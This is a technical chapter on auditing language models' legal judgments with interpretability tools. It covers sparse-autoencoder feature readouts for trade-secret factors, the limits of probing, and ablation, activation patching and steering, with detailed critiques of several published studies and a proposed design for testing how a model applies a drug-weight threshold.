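Random features are a weak baseline, since most features are inactive on any given token. The comparison shows that the choice of feature matters, but not that the chosen feature represents the legal concept. Identifying some factors well also takes several features. For F14 (the defendant used restricted materials), the single-feature AUCs were 0.861, 0.911 and 0.893, and using five features raised them to between 0.965 and 0.970.

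An autoencoder is worth using because people can inspect a few features, though it does not usually make better predictions. Kantamneni and colleagues tried autoencoder readouts on 113 classification tasks and found no consistent gain over ordinary methods. The readouts often did worse on examples unlike the training data. Selecting features by score can also pick irrelevant ones. When the team selected eight features to detect the phrase "living room", one responded to materials for scientific experiments.

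Zhang and Ashley checked whether feature selection was stable in Qwen3-8B. They drew three new samples from the training passages, selected five features each time, and scored the overlap between two sets by dividing the number of shared features by the number that appeared in either set. Two sets that share four features score 4/6 ≈ 0.67, and two that share three score 3/7 ≈ 0.43. The average score reached their threshold of 0.6 for 22 of the 26 factors, all except F2, F8, F11 and F24. Over ten further samples, each of these four drew on only eight or nine different features in total, and the retrained readouts gave those features similar relative weights, so the predictions were more stable than the lists of features.

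### From a passage about paint to one feature

Take an invented passage that expresses F16: "Any competent chemist could work out the plaintiff's formula by analysing a tin of its paint." Qwen3-1.7B processes it as follows:

1. At layer 7 of 28, the model has computed 2,048 activations for each token.
2. The autoencoder for that layer turns each token's activations into 32,768 features, at most 100 of them active.
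3. The readout takes feature 20148 and averages its strength over the tokens.
4. It converts the average into a score for F16.

The best single feature for F16 is number 790 at layer 9 in Qwen3-8B and number 4610 at layer 20 in Gemma-2 2B. Each feature number has meaning only within the autoencoder it comes from.

The passage "The defendant's chemist worked out the plaintiff's formula by analysing a tin of its paint" instead expresses F25. In Qwen3-1.7B, the best single feature for F25 is again number 20148 at layer 7, so the same feature helps predict both what somebody could do (F16) and what the defendant did (F25). The difference between the two can decide a case, and the plaintiff relied on it in the earlier dispute over a paint formula. In the other two models, F16 and F25 have different best features.

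A readout can score well on F25 without making this distinction. The test set has about 135 passages for each factor, so the F25 readout has to separate about 135 passages from roughly 3,800 others, of which about 135 concern F16. Suppose it ranks F25 above every unrelated passage but does no better than chance between F25 and F16:

AUC = (3,665 × 1 + 135 × 0.5) / 3,800 ≈ 0.98

The F16 readout may never have been tested on F25 passages. Zhang and Ashley excluded passages whose factor implies F16, and F25 presumably does, since anything the defendant did must have been possible. The probes that use all the activations do better. An AUC of 0.998 is too high for a probe that confuses F25 with F16, so the full activations must contain something that separates them. It could be the legal difference, or just the difference between "could work out" and "worked out".

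A similar overlap occurs between F24 (the information was available from public sources) and F27 (the plaintiff disclosed it in a public forum). They share feature 39452 at layer 18 in Qwen3-8B and feature 15378 at layer 13 in Gemma-2 2B. The shared feature in each model may respond to public availability in general, which both factors plausibly involve. But under F24 somebody other than the plaintiff may have published the information. An auditor therefore could not use the shared feature alone to check whether a model represented who made the disclosure. F24 is one of the four factors with less stable features in Qwen3-8B, but the same overlap in Gemma-2 2B makes a coincidence less likely.

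### Concept or vocabulary

Belinkov points out that a probe's score means little without a comparison. Zhang and Ashley compared their probes with a classifier that used only single words and pairs of adjacent words, weighted by a standard formula called TF-IDF, and it also had a near-perfect AUC. Passages about F16 tend to contain words such as "analyse" and "reverse-engineer", which a program can detect without representing their meaning. Zhang and Ashley accept that their probe results do not separate a factor from the wording that expresses it. The single features do not separate them either.

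Even a very informative feature may track the topic rather than the point at issue. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) examines a probe trained to tell positive from negative sentiment, whose most informative feature was present in 87 of 100 cases but was about equally strong for both sentiments. In a trade secret case, a feature that responds to any mention of locks and passwords could likewise help find passages about security measures without indicating whether the plaintiff took them.

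Choosing a deeper layer does not reliably remove sensitivity to wording. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) warns against assuming that models move smoothly from wording to meaning from layer to layer, because this sensitivity can persist even where individual words become harder to decode. Zhang and Ashley found the best single features at all three depths.

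Choo and colleagues show how to test whether probes depend on wording. They trained probes to detect three properties of a user's request, such as whether answering it requires outside information, and then wrote requests with misleading words. In one, the user asks how many cables are listed in a report called "Current Stock", which sounds like a question about live inventory, but the request itself gives the number. On ordinary requests, the probes got all three labels right 92.5 to 94.8 per cent of the time, compared with 83.3 per cent for a classifier based on words and word pairs. On the misleading requests, the probes fell to between 58.2 and 62.3 per cent and the word classifier to 38.6. The activations therefore contained more than vocabulary, but the probes still lost about a third of their accuracy.

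### A contrast set for reverse engineering

A contrast set for F16 and F25 would change the legal facts while keeping the wording similar, and change the wording while keeping the legal facts the same. Zhang and Ashley recommend passages of this kind for future work. These are invented examples:

| Passage | F16 | F25 |
|---|---|---|
| A chemist could work out the plaintiff's formula by analysing the paint. | Yes | No |
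| No chemist could work out the plaintiff's formula by analysing the paint. | No | No |
| Every ingredient and its proportion show up when a laboratory tests a dried sample of the plaintiff's paint. | Yes | No |
| The defendant's chemist worked out the plaintiff's formula by analysing the paint. | Yes | Yes |
| The defendant's chemist tried to work out the plaintiff's formula by analysing the paint, but failed. | Open | No |
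| A chemist could work out a rival's formula by analysing its paint, but not the plaintiff's. | No | No |

Lawyers should label the passages without seeing the readout's scores, and the auditor should drop any passages on which they disagree. The two passages in each pair should be about the same length, because some of the original passages with and without a factor differed in length. The auditor should also finalize the readout and its layer before the test, since a readout retrained on these passages could learn their wording too.

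The auditor can then pair each passage that has the factor with a similar one that lacks it, and count how often the readout gives the first a higher score. With 100 independent pairs, a readout that ignored the legal difference would be right about 50 times, and would reach 60 or more only about 3 per cent of the time. She must also test the word classifier on the same pairs. Suppose the readout is right on 90 of them. If the word classifier is also right on 90, the vocabulary in the contrast set still reveals which passage has the factor. If the classifier is right on only about 50, she has good evidence that the activations contain more than the words and word pairs she controlled for.

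### Information that the model does not use

Even if a readout passed this test, it would not show that F16 affects a verdict. A probe can find information that the model does not use, which Belinkov calls a main limitation of the method. Zhang and Ashley's models were given short passages and never decided a case, so they produced no verdicts that F16 could have affected.

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) showed with older language systems that a probe can detect information a model does not need for its task. They trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences, so tense could not help with the task. A probe could still tell from one model's activations whether a new sentence was in the past or present tense with 82.8 per cent accuracy, compared with 82.9 per cent when the training sentences had mixed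 tenses. Some of this information came from the word representations the models started with.

Newer models can also contain information at a point where they do not use it. Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, had the model Qwen2.5-7B name the capital of a given city's country. The model never wrote the country's name. From layer 12 onwards, a simple classifier could identify the country from the activations at the last token of the prompt at least 92 per cent of the time. But replacing all the activations at that token with those from a prompt about another country did not change the answer, at least up to layer 20. The same replacement at the city's name changed the answer to the other country's capital in more than 80 per cent of prompts. Because Zhang and Ashley average over a whole passage, their readouts cannot even show which words a factor can be read from.

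A failed probe is also weak evidence that information is missing. Merin changed one digit in a question and found that this altered the activations at the last token, although an ordinary probe usually could not identify the digit from them.

In Steven Brooks's case, a probe might reliably detect the claim that he uses 3 to 4 grams a day even if the model would convict him with or without that claim in the file. To test whether the claim affects the verdict, an auditor has to change the file or intervene on the activations.

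### What the readouts offer an auditor

Zhang and Ashley give a layer and a feature number for each of the 26 factors in each of the three models. An auditor can run new passages through one of these models and compare the feature's strength with a lawyer's reading of the factor definition. A readout with five features is almost as easy to examine, because its score is the sum of five contributions and a constant. If the readout wrongly indicates that the plaintiff took security measures, the auditor can see which feature raised the score and look for other passages where that feature is strong.

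The readouts may also help to explain mistakes. Suppose a model's summary of a case leaves out the plaintiff's security measures. If the readout detects them in the original file, the information was available in the activations and the problem probably arose later, perhaps when the model wrote the summary. Choo and colleagues found many such gaps between activations and output. For Llama 3.1 8B, the probes were right and the model's written classification was wrong on 29.6 per cent of requests, while the reverse occurred on 3.6 per cent. The comparison is somewhat unequal, because the probes were trained on 1,600 examples and the model was given four.

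A readout with a high AUC can still give an auditor mostly false warnings when the concept is rare. Suppose a readout detects 90 per cent of F16 passages and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others. In a set with 135 F16 passages and 3,800 others, it would flag about 120 correctly and 190 wrongly. Zhang and Ashley recommend reporting results at fixed cut-offs as well as AUC, and testing the readouts on full judicial opinions and case files, where factors occur together and parties dispute the facts.

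Features also need to be named carefully, because a label may describe when a feature is active rather than what it causes. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) reports this problem in two small models. The method also requires access to activations, which a court may not have if it rents a model from a supplier. To audit the Brooks case this way, lawyers would first have to define factors for drug offences and collect labelled passages for each. If the supplier then changed the model, the auditor would have to check every feature again.

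## Intervening inside a model to test what causes a judgment

An auditor can test whether a model uses a piece of information by altering the activations that carry it and checking whether the verdict changes. She can switch a component off (ablation), copy activations from one run into another (activation patching), or push activations in a chosen direction (steering). One study used steering to shift a model's moral judgments, and another switched off neurons that seemed important for law exams. Both interventions changed what the models wrote, but neither study showed that a particular component applies a legal rule.

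### Why reading is not enough

A probe may detect the weight of the drugs in Steven Brooks's file even if the model convicted him because of the word "paraphernalia". To find out whether the weight mattered, the auditor runs the same file twice with random word choice turned off, and in one run she alters only the activations that represent the weight. Nothing else differs between the runs, so her alteration must cause any change in the verdict. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, says that such patching therefore permits definitive causal claims. That is true of the altered run, but what the result implies about the model's ordinary behaviour depends on the method and the accompanying comparisons.

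### Ablation

To ablate a component, the auditor replaces its output with zero or with its average. The component may be a neuron, which is a single unit in a layer, or an attention head, one of several units in a layer that move information between positions in the text. *Characterize Then Distill* (2026), which studied a model reading patients' notes, measures how necessary a component is by the share of the decision margin that disappears. If the logit for "guilty" exceeds the logit for "innocent" by 2.0 before the ablation and by 0.5 after it, the share is

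(2.0 − 0.5) / 2.0 = 0.75

A share above 1 means that the verdict has changed.

*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) calls ablation the strongest available method for establishing causes in neural networks, but mentions two complications. Setting a component's output to zero may give later layers an input they never receive in normal use, and they may fail for that reason alone. The component may also have several functions, so the verdict may change because ablation disrupted one unrelated to law. A verdict may also survive ablation because other components carry the same information, which can make the ablated component wrongly appear irrelevant.

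Searching through many components also produces false discoveries. *Characterize Then Distill* applied its procedure to points in the text where the model had nothing to decide. After a standard statistical correction, the procedure still labelled 309 of 1,600 attention heads as supporting the decision and 282 as opposing it. An auditor should therefore also run her search on cases where there is nothing to find, and discount the heads it flags there.

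### Activation patching

Patching needs two files that differ in one respect. Take the short version of the Brooks file, in which the prosecution relies on the presumption alone, once with 47 grams and once with 27. The margin is now the logit for intent to distribute minus the logit for simple possession, and the numbers are invented:

1. The auditor runs the 47-gram file and saves its activations. The margin is +2.0, so the model finds intent.
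2. She runs the 27-gram file. The margin is −1.0, so the model finds simple possession.
3. She runs the 27-gram file again, but at one layer and one token she replaces the activations with the saved ones. The remaining layers finish the calculation, and the margin is now +1.4.

A recovery score shows how far the patched run has moved from the second result towards the first:

recovery = (patched − destination) / (source − destination) = (1.4 + 1.0) / (2.0 + 1.0) = 0.8

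The two files must have the same number of tokens so that their positions match. Their original margins must also differ by a reasonable amount. If the margins were 0.05 and 0, a patch that moved the second by only 0.04 would also score 0.8. Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, guard against this by repeating their analysis without pairs whose margins differ by less than 0.1.

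One study used patching to examine how models read short computer programs with misleading names or comments. Patching the altered words in an early layer gave a median recovery of 1.01, and patching the last token in a late layer gave 1.00. Both results are expected, because replacing a word's activations near the start of the calculation is almost the same as replacing the word, and replacing the last token's activations near the end is almost the same as replacing the answer. Patching a few tokens in between gave a median recovery of 0.52 around layers 10 and 11. This result is more informative because it shows where the model moves the information before it answers. In a drug case, one of these intermediate tokens might be the word "threshold".

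The auditor should patch in both directions, since copying the 27-gram activations into the 47-gram run ought to remove the finding of intent. She can also blend the two sets of activations to see how much she must replace to change the verdict. *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts* (2026) does this at a quarter, half, three quarters and full strength. A run with no patching should reproduce the original result exactly. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) reports this check, which catches software errors.

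A successful patch shows that the copied activations contain enough information to change the verdict on that pair of files. Patching can also show that information readable from the activations does not affect the answer, as Merin found for the country at the last token.

### Steering

For steering, the auditor adds a vector v to the activations h, multiplied by a strength α:

h′ = h + αv

An auditor can add a vector to a model's activations, usually the difference between the activations for two contrasting texts. A changed verdict shows that the model responds to the added vector, but not that its activations move in that direction when it judges a case without intervention. Because a large enough vector in almost any direction will change something, the auditor also needs to test other vectors of the same length.

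A null result can also mislead. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes software that pushed a feature the wrong way because its direction was the reverse of what the programmers had assumed. The output could not fall below zero, so the measured effect was exactly 0.0 even though the feature did affect the output.

### Pushing a model towards "justified"

In *Which Neurons Nudge Normative Stance?*, Liga and Yu (2025) steered the moral judgments of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They used 284 minimal pairs, which are pairs of prompts that differ by a short phrase and call for opposite judgments, such as "Lying to save lives is morally…" and "Lying to save face is morally…". They call the model's stance permissive if it prefers continuations such as "justified" and "acceptable", and restrictive if it prefers "wrong" or "unacceptable".

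For each pair, Liga and Yu recorded the activations at the last token in ten of the model's 32 layers, specifically the output of the network that transforms each position separately. They subtracted the activations for the base prompt from those for its counterpart and divided the difference by its length, which gives a vector of length 1. They then ran the base prompt again and added

α × s × σ × v

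at the last token. Here σ is the standard deviation of the activations in that layer, and s is +1 or −1. To choose s, they made a trial run and reversed the vector if it had pushed the margin the wrong way. They also divided the push by √10 because they were steering ten layers at once.

They measured the result by the shift in the logit margin:

Δ = (permissive − restrictive, after steering) − (permissive − restrictive, before steering)

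The threshold for counting a shift was 0.078, the 95th percentile of the absolute shifts that steering produced on neutral prompts such as "The weather today is…"

This simplified example uses invented numbers and a single layer with two activations. The base prompt, "Lying to save face is morally", produces activations (1, 2), and its counterpart about saving lives produces (4, 6).

1. The difference is (3, 4). Its length is 5, so v = (0.6, 0.8).
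2. The standard deviation of 1 and 2 is 0.5. At strength 1.2, the push is 1.2 × 0.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.36, 0.48), and the steered activations are (1.36, 2.48).
3. Before steering, the logits are 3.00 for "justified" and 4.00 for "wrong", a margin of −1.00.
4. After steering, they are 3.06 and 3.96, a margin of −0.90.
5. The shift is 0.10. It exceeds 0.078, so the pair counts as a success.

The model still assigns a higher probability to "wrong" than to "justified". A shift of 0.078 multiplies the odds of "justified" against "wrong" by e^0.078, or about 1.08, so an intervention can count as a success even when its effect is far too small to change the answer.

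### What the 20.1 per cent means

Liga and Yu tried six strengths on the same 284 pairs:

| Strength α | −1.2 | −1.0 | −0.8 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs that succeeded | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 10 | 57 |
| Share | 0.7% | 1.1% | 0.4% | 2.1% | 3.5% | 20.1% |

The headline figure is 20.1 per cent, but the threshold comes from neutral prompts steered at strengths of 1.0 or less. It was set so that 5 per cent of those neutral trials exceeded it in one direction or the other. At the same strengths, no more than 3.5 per cent of trials on the moral pairs exceeded it, so on this measure steering had no more effect on prompts about lying and stealing than on prompts about the weather.

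The jump at 1.2 may come from the fixed threshold. If every shift grows in proportion to the strength, a pair that shifts by 0.07 at strength 1.0 shifts by 0.084 at 1.2 and becomes a success. But the neutral prompts would also shift more, so a threshold measured at 1.2 would be about 0.094, and the success rate would still be 3.5 per cent. Real shifts may not grow so regularly, so testing this explanation would require steering neutral prompts at 1.2.

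Liga and Yu also acknowledge that choosing the best strength on the same pairs they report can inflate the result. The 284 pairs are far from independent. Liga and Yu started from a set of contrasts and made variants by replacing "morally" with "ethically", inserting "is generally" or adding an opening such as "In general". A vector that works for one version of "Helping others" and "Harming others" will probably work for the rest, so the sample provides much less evidence than 284 independent pairs would.

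The paper reports that steering at strength 1.2 shifted 278 of the 284 pairs in the permissive direction and only 6 in the restrictive one. The trial runs make this result likely whatever the vector represents, although it looks more impressive than the 20.1 per cent. A tester who takes a random vector, checks which way it pushes the margin and reverses it when necessary will usually get a push in the direction she wants. The paper also compares the 278 with 253 permissive pairs before steering. If both figures count the pairs for which the permissive answer was ahead, steering increased that count by only 25.

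### Five neurons and a perfect score

Liga and Yu then steered only the few neurons in two late layers whose activations differed most between the two prompts. Steering one neuron per layer "flipped" 89.1 per cent of pairs, and steering five or ten flipped all of them. Steering in the opposite direction reversed the effect in 88.7 per cent of pairs with one neuron per layer and in all pairs with five.

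A flip almost certainly means that the margin shifted rather than that the answer changed. The threshold for neurons was 0.039, half the usual one, and a shift of that size multiplies the odds by only 1.04. If 253 of the 284 prompts already had a permissive answer, pushing the model toward permissive answers could not have reversed them.

The five neurons' advantage over the full vector is also less surprising given the sizes of the pushes. The formula for neurons pushes each one by 1.2σ, so five of them give a push of length 1.2 × √5 ≈ 2.7σ in each layer, compared with 1.2/√10 ≈ 0.4σ for the full vector. Liga and Yu suggest that steering a few neurons concentrates the causal effect and stops the layers from cancelling one another out, but a stronger push and a lower threshold could explain the same result. Trial runs again set the sign for each neuron, and for a small push the opposite sign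 will usually have the opposite effect. To show that these five neurons are special, the researchers would have to give five random ones the same treatment, a placebo test they leave to future work.

Finally, the study reports perfect specificity, because steering left the output unchanged in all 852 checks on neutral prompts. On these prompts, the software used a mask that kept steering inactive unless the last position was marked as active. If that position wasn't marked during the checks, the outputs had to be identical. The description doesn't say whether it was, although the threshold of 0.078 shows that steering did affect neutral prompts during calibration. Even with steering active, the check was lenient because it compared only the words the model wrote, and a shift of 0.078 will hardly ever stop a model from completing "The capital of France is" with "Paris". Most of the successes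 on moral pairs would also have counted as no effect under this check.

### Moral judgment or judgment in general

None of the prompts mentions a law. Lying to save face is usually legal, and stealing to save lives may be a crime even if most people would forgive it. Liga and Yu compare their prompt pairs to small changes of fact that can reverse a legal judgment, but a vector that separates "justified" from "wrong" might only separate good things from bad ones.

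Two of the same researchers and a colleague have since tested this in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026). They compared moral pairs with pairs about prudence, etiquette, aesthetics and evidence, and with purely descriptive pairs. Five annotators who did not know the intended categories checked the pairs, and 227 passed. The researchers wrote down their hypotheses and planned analyses before running any of the new pairs through the 14 models.

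Ten attention heads in each model had already been found to change moral answers when patched. The new study measures how much of the total effect of all heads comes from these ten. It uses a share because almost every head has a larger effect on moral prompts. In an invented example, the ten heads might account for 3 of 10 logits on a moral pair and 1.5 of 5 on a pair about manners. Their effect is twice as large on the moral pair, but their share is 30 per cent on both.

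The heads contributed about as much to judging a rude remark or a risky shortcut as to judging a theft. The share for moral pairs divided by the share for other normative pairs was 1.00 (97.5 per cent confidence interval 0.92 to 1.07) with the word "morally" in the prompt and 0.90 without it. Removing the heads reduced the models' preference for the better version of a pair by a fifth to a quarter. On 400 ethical scenarios from an existing benchmark, it reduced the difference the models drew between acceptable and unacceptable conduct by 37 to 39 per cent, compared with 1 to 3 per cent when ten random heads were removed. Steering along a single direction shifted moral, other normative and descriptive judgments alike in all 14 models.

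This is much better evidence than the earlier study offered, and it casts doubt on whether the earlier vectors were specifically moral. The later study did find a small effect specific to morality. In seven of the eight models tested, removing the direction that carried information about the type of standard weakened moral preferences by 2 to 11 per cent, and weakened the others less or not at all. The study did not test legal standards, but a legal study could do so by asking the same questions about conduct that is legal but rude, or illegal but kind.

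### Switching off neurons on law exams

In *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning*, Onami, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on questions about law itself, using three benchmarks: LexEval (Chinese law), the CaseHOLD task from LexGLUE (US law) and LEXam (Swiss law exams). For comparison, they used GSM8K (mathematics), MedQA (medicine), PIQA (physical common sense) and WMT19 (translation).

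Models of this size have around a million neurons by the study's count, too many to switch off one at a time. The researchers therefore estimated each neuron's importance from its activation h and a gradient:

A = h × ∂P/∂h

P is the probability of the right answer, and the gradient ∂P/∂h is the rate at which P changes with the activation h. If a neuron has an activation of 2 and a gradient of 0.03, its score is 2 × 0.03 = 0.06, so switching it off should lower the probability of the right answer by about 6 percentage points. This is only an estimate, because the gradient may change as the activation falls from 2 to 0. Onami and colleagues averaged the scores over training questions, selected the top 0.5 per cent of neurons for each benchmark, and set their activations to zero on separate test questions. They also switched off the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

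The results for two of the models on the legal benchmarks, in per cent correct, were:

| Model and benchmark | Unaltered | Selected neurons off | Random neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, LexEval | 64.5 | 0.0 | 59.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, LexGLUE | 67.8 | 0.2 | 65.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, LEXam | 14.2 | 1.4 | 43.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, LexEval | 25.0 | 0.0 | 46.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, LexGLUE | 53.4 | 0.0 | 64.4 |
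| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, LEXam | 35.0 | 0.0 | 9.8 |

The score clearly finds neurons that the models need for these tests, but it is less clear what those neurons do. Using separate questions for selection and testing avoids the tuning problem in Liga and Yu's study.

### Scores below chance

CaseHOLD questions have five options, so a model guessing at random would get about 20 per cent right. With the selected neurons switched off, Qwen3-8B got 0.2 per cent. Losing legal knowledge alone cannot explain a score this far below chance. The model probably stopped giving answers that the scoring software could recognize, though it may also have systematically avoided the right option.

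In an invented example, a damaged model gives a readable answer to 2 per cent of the questions and gets 60 per cent of those right, so its accuracy is 0.02 × 0.60 = 1.2 per cent. If it instead answers every question but has lost its legal knowledge, its accuracy is about 20 per cent. Reporting the share of readable answers would distinguish the two cases.

The way Onami and colleagues select neurons makes the first explanation likely. The right answer in a multiple-choice test is typically a letter, so any neuron that helps the model write a letter at all will raise the probability of the right one and score highly, whatever the subject.

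Other experiments show that the answer format can matter a lot. In *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), models gave wrong yes-or-no answers about cause and effect even though a probe could read the right direction from their activations at least 94 per cent of the time. When the options were labelled A and B, the models were almost always right. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) separates choosing an answer from matching it to a letter, by patching between questions that differ either in the letter of the right option or in its content. A legal study could do the same by first moving the correct holding from B to D, and then keeping the correct option at B but changing the law so that a different holding is correct.

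The second warning sign is that switching off random neurons often raised the scores. Qwen3-8B rose from 14.2 to 43.6 per cent on LEXam. Across the seven models and three legal benchmarks, random ablation raised 13 of the 21 scores, lowered 7 and left one unchanged. Some of the falls were large, such as Gemma-3-12b-it's drop from 39.8 to 7.4 per cent on LEXam. Onami and colleagues' claim that random ablation leaves performance almost identical is true of some models and benchmarks but not of the results as a whole.

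Removing random parts of Qwen3-8B probably raised its score on Swiss law by changing the form of its answers, not by improving its legal knowledge. The software had probably marked many of the unaltered model's answers as wrong because of their form. Some scores from other unaltered models support this explanation. Gemma-4-E4B-it got 0.76 per cent on PIQA, where each question has two options and guessing gives 50 per cent. GPT-OSS-20B got 11.2 per cent on the same test, and 23.1 per cent when the researchers switched off the neurons that were supposed to help it.

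The random neurons are also a weak comparison. A neuron usually needs a high activation to get a high score, whereas a random neuron may be nearly inactive, so setting it to zero changes little. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-OSS-20B, the selected neurons were also concentrated in one part of the attention mechanism. A fairer control would switch off equally active neurons in the same places.

### Legal neurons or multiple-choice neurons

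The neurons selected for the three legal benchmarks overlapped more than usual in five of the seven models. In three of them, switching off the neurons for one legal benchmark also tended weakly to lower scores on the other two. Onami and colleagues take this as a sign that models have legal components that work across jurisdictions.

However, the legal neurons also overlapped substantially with those for MedQA and PIQA in four models. These benchmarks test medicine and physical common sense, which have little to do with law, but they are multiple-choice like the legal benchmarks, unlike those for mathematics and translation. Neurons that handle the answer format would produce this pattern. GPT-OSS-20B is a partial exception, because its legal neurons overlapped with those for mathematics and medicine.

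Some neurons were in the top 0.5 per cent for all seven benchmarks, including translation. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had 2,055 of these shared neurons among the 5,570 selected, Qwen3-8B had 316 among 5,529, and GPT-OSS-20B had none. When the researchers left the shared neurons on and switched off the other selected ones, accuracy fell only on the benchmark used to select those neurons. This result held for every model and is the study's best evidence for specialized neurons.

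If switching off the remaining LexEval neurons harms performance only on LexEval, those neurons do not help with US or Swiss law, which counts against a general legal component. They might help with Chinese law, the Chinese language or the wording of LexEval's questions. Testing the model on Chinese legal questions in English, and on Chinese-language questions about other subjects in the same format, would help to separate these possibilities.

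### Steering an actual decision

Few published interventions concern legal judgments directly. The nearest example from 2026 is about mortgages, where discrimination law applies. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave Gemma-3-12B-IT 1,500 pairs of applications that were identical except for names associated with Black or White Americans. They allowed the model to answer only with the letter for approval or the letter for denial, so malformed answers could not distort the results. The approval rates were almost equal, at 27.1 and 27.3 per cent.

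They then averaged the difference in activations between the two versions of each application and used it to steer the model. In layers 18 to 24, at the highest strength, steering towards the average for Black applicants turned almost all of the 32 approved applications with White names into denials. Steering the other way had little effect on applications with Black names, and neither direction turned many denials into approvals. The effects were also asymmetric in Qwen2.5-14B, but there the applications with Black names were more sensitive.

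As a placebo, Tripathy and Buckmann built vectors from pairs of names associated with the same race, and these changed far fewer decisions. Liga and Yu's study lacks this kind of comparison. But the placebo vectors were also much shorter, and the steering formula multiplied each vector by the same strength without first making the lengths equal. Part of the difference may therefore be due to weaker steering.

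The steering strengths were also extreme. The difference between the groups was about 1 per cent of the size of the activations, so at strength 40 the push was about 40 per cent of their size. The experiment shows that the model contains information about race that could change its decisions under strong steering, but not that race affected any decision without steering. The equal approval rates suggest that race had no such effect. An auditor should report this as a vulnerability rather than as discrimination against a particular applicant.

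Steering can also continue while a model writes out its reasoning. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) builds vectors from the contrast between stable and unstable moral reasoning and adds them at every step as the model writes. This resembles drafting a judgment more closely than a test of a single next word does, though it again concerns morality rather than law.

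### What a convincing legal study would need

A study of the 28-gram presumption could combine the best parts of these experiments. Suppose researchers believe that certain attention heads compare the weight of the drugs with the legal threshold. They would copy the output of those heads between the two files in each row of this table, using the short version of the Brooks file for the legal pairs:

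| The two files | Should the answer differ? | Expected effect of patching, if the heads apply the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 47 or 27 grams, threshold of 28 | Yes | Changes the verdict |
| Threshold of 28 or 60, both with 47 grams | Yes | Changes the verdict |
| 47 or 57 grams, threshold of 28 | No | Little or none |
| Brooks is 47 or 27 years old | No | None |
| A parcel of 47 or 27 kilos, courier's limit of 28 | Yes | Changes the answer only if the heads compare numbers in general |

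The last row is the equivalent of Liga and colleagues' pairs about manners and prudence. A positive result there would mean that the heads are not specific to law, though they could still affect the verdict.

The study would then need the following steps:

1. Lawyers write the pairs and agree on the expected verdicts before anyone runs a model. They cover many statutes, because fifty paraphrases of one rule are closer to one test than to fifty.
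2. The researchers write down their analysis in advance. They find the components on one set of statutes, choose the strength of any steering on another, and report results only for a third.
3. They count changed verdicts as well as shifts in the margin, and report how many answers are readable. They repeat the test with a different answer format.
4. They test the components in several ways. Ablation should weaken the correct verdict, patching should work in both directions, and steering should work at strengths close to the differences that occur between real files. Zhang and Ashley propose similar tests for their trade secret factors.
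5. They compare every result with placebos: random vectors of the same length, with signs chosen by the same trial runs, and random components that are equally active in the same layers. They set any threshold at the strength they report.
6. They check for damage with the same measure they use for success. If a shift of 0.078 counts as an effect on a drug case, it also counts as an effect on a question about the weather.
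7. They repeat the study on full case files and on the model that the court uses.

Suppose a study has 100 independent pairs whose verdicts should differ, and patching the chosen heads changes the verdict in 70. If patching random heads changes it in 65, the study provides very little evidence that the chosen heads matter. If patching random heads changes it in only 5, and the chosen heads also behave as expected in the other rows, an auditor can reasonably say that the chosen heads help this model apply thresholds in files of this kind. She would need different pairs to find out how the model decides whether Brooks's explanation is sufficient, and lawyers would first have to agree on which changes to that explanation should matter.

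## How much weight mechanistic findings can bear

An expert might tell an appeal court that she has found the part of a model that compared 47 grams with 28. Another expert using equally reasonable settings might find a different part. The first expert may also have relied on a quick but inaccurate calculation of which parts matter, or given the part a misleading name. Researchers documented all of these problems in 2026, mostly in small open models. Even if a flawless analysis showed what caused the verdict, the court would still have to decide whether the law allows that cause.

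### Several mechanisms for one behaviour

Researchers often describe a mechanism as a circuit, a set of components and connections that they believe produces a behaviour. Models that behave identically can have different circuits. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) describes 30 small networks trained to track whether a string of binary digits contains an odd or even number of ones. All 30 reached 100 per cent accuracy. The researchers swapped activations between inputs to find the smallest set of units that carried the answer more than 90 per cent of the time. This set had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

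A single model can also contain several circuits that each seem to account for the same answer. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that such alternatives are common when a model is unsure of its answer and less common when it is confident. This is a problem for courts because they most need explanations on close questions, such as whether Steven Brooks's evidence of personal use is sufficient.

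The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to file documentation that includes the system's "general logic". *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) examined whether two competent analysts with the same model and the same tool would file the same statement. Mahale used GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, and the simple task of working out that "Mary" should come next in a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". He varied seven choices that an analyst has to make, such as how to switch components off and how to score a circuit, using only settings from published software. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a usable circuit. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers performed the task and how widely the work was spread.

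The flip rate is the chance that two of these analyses lead to different statements. If six of ten analyses point to early layers, three to late layers and one to middle layers, it is

1 − (6×5 + 3×2 + 1×0) / (10×9) = 0.6

Mahale's flip rate was 73.2 per cent. The most common statement, from 41.1 per cent of the analyses, placed the computation in early layers, and the second most common, from 28.5 per cent, placed it in late layers. Part of the disagreement arose because the circuits differed in size. When he compared only circuits of equal size and left size out of the statement, the flip rate fell to 27.1 per cent. Random circuits of equal size had a higher flip rate, 38.2 per cent, so the analyses did better than chance.

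*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) replies, based on models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, that circuits made of different parts can carry out the same computation. If so, the analysts agree about what the model does and disagree only about which parts do it. Mahale checked whether his circuits got the same examples right. They agreed on 60 per cent, barely more than chance, so the circuits in his data were not interchangeable.

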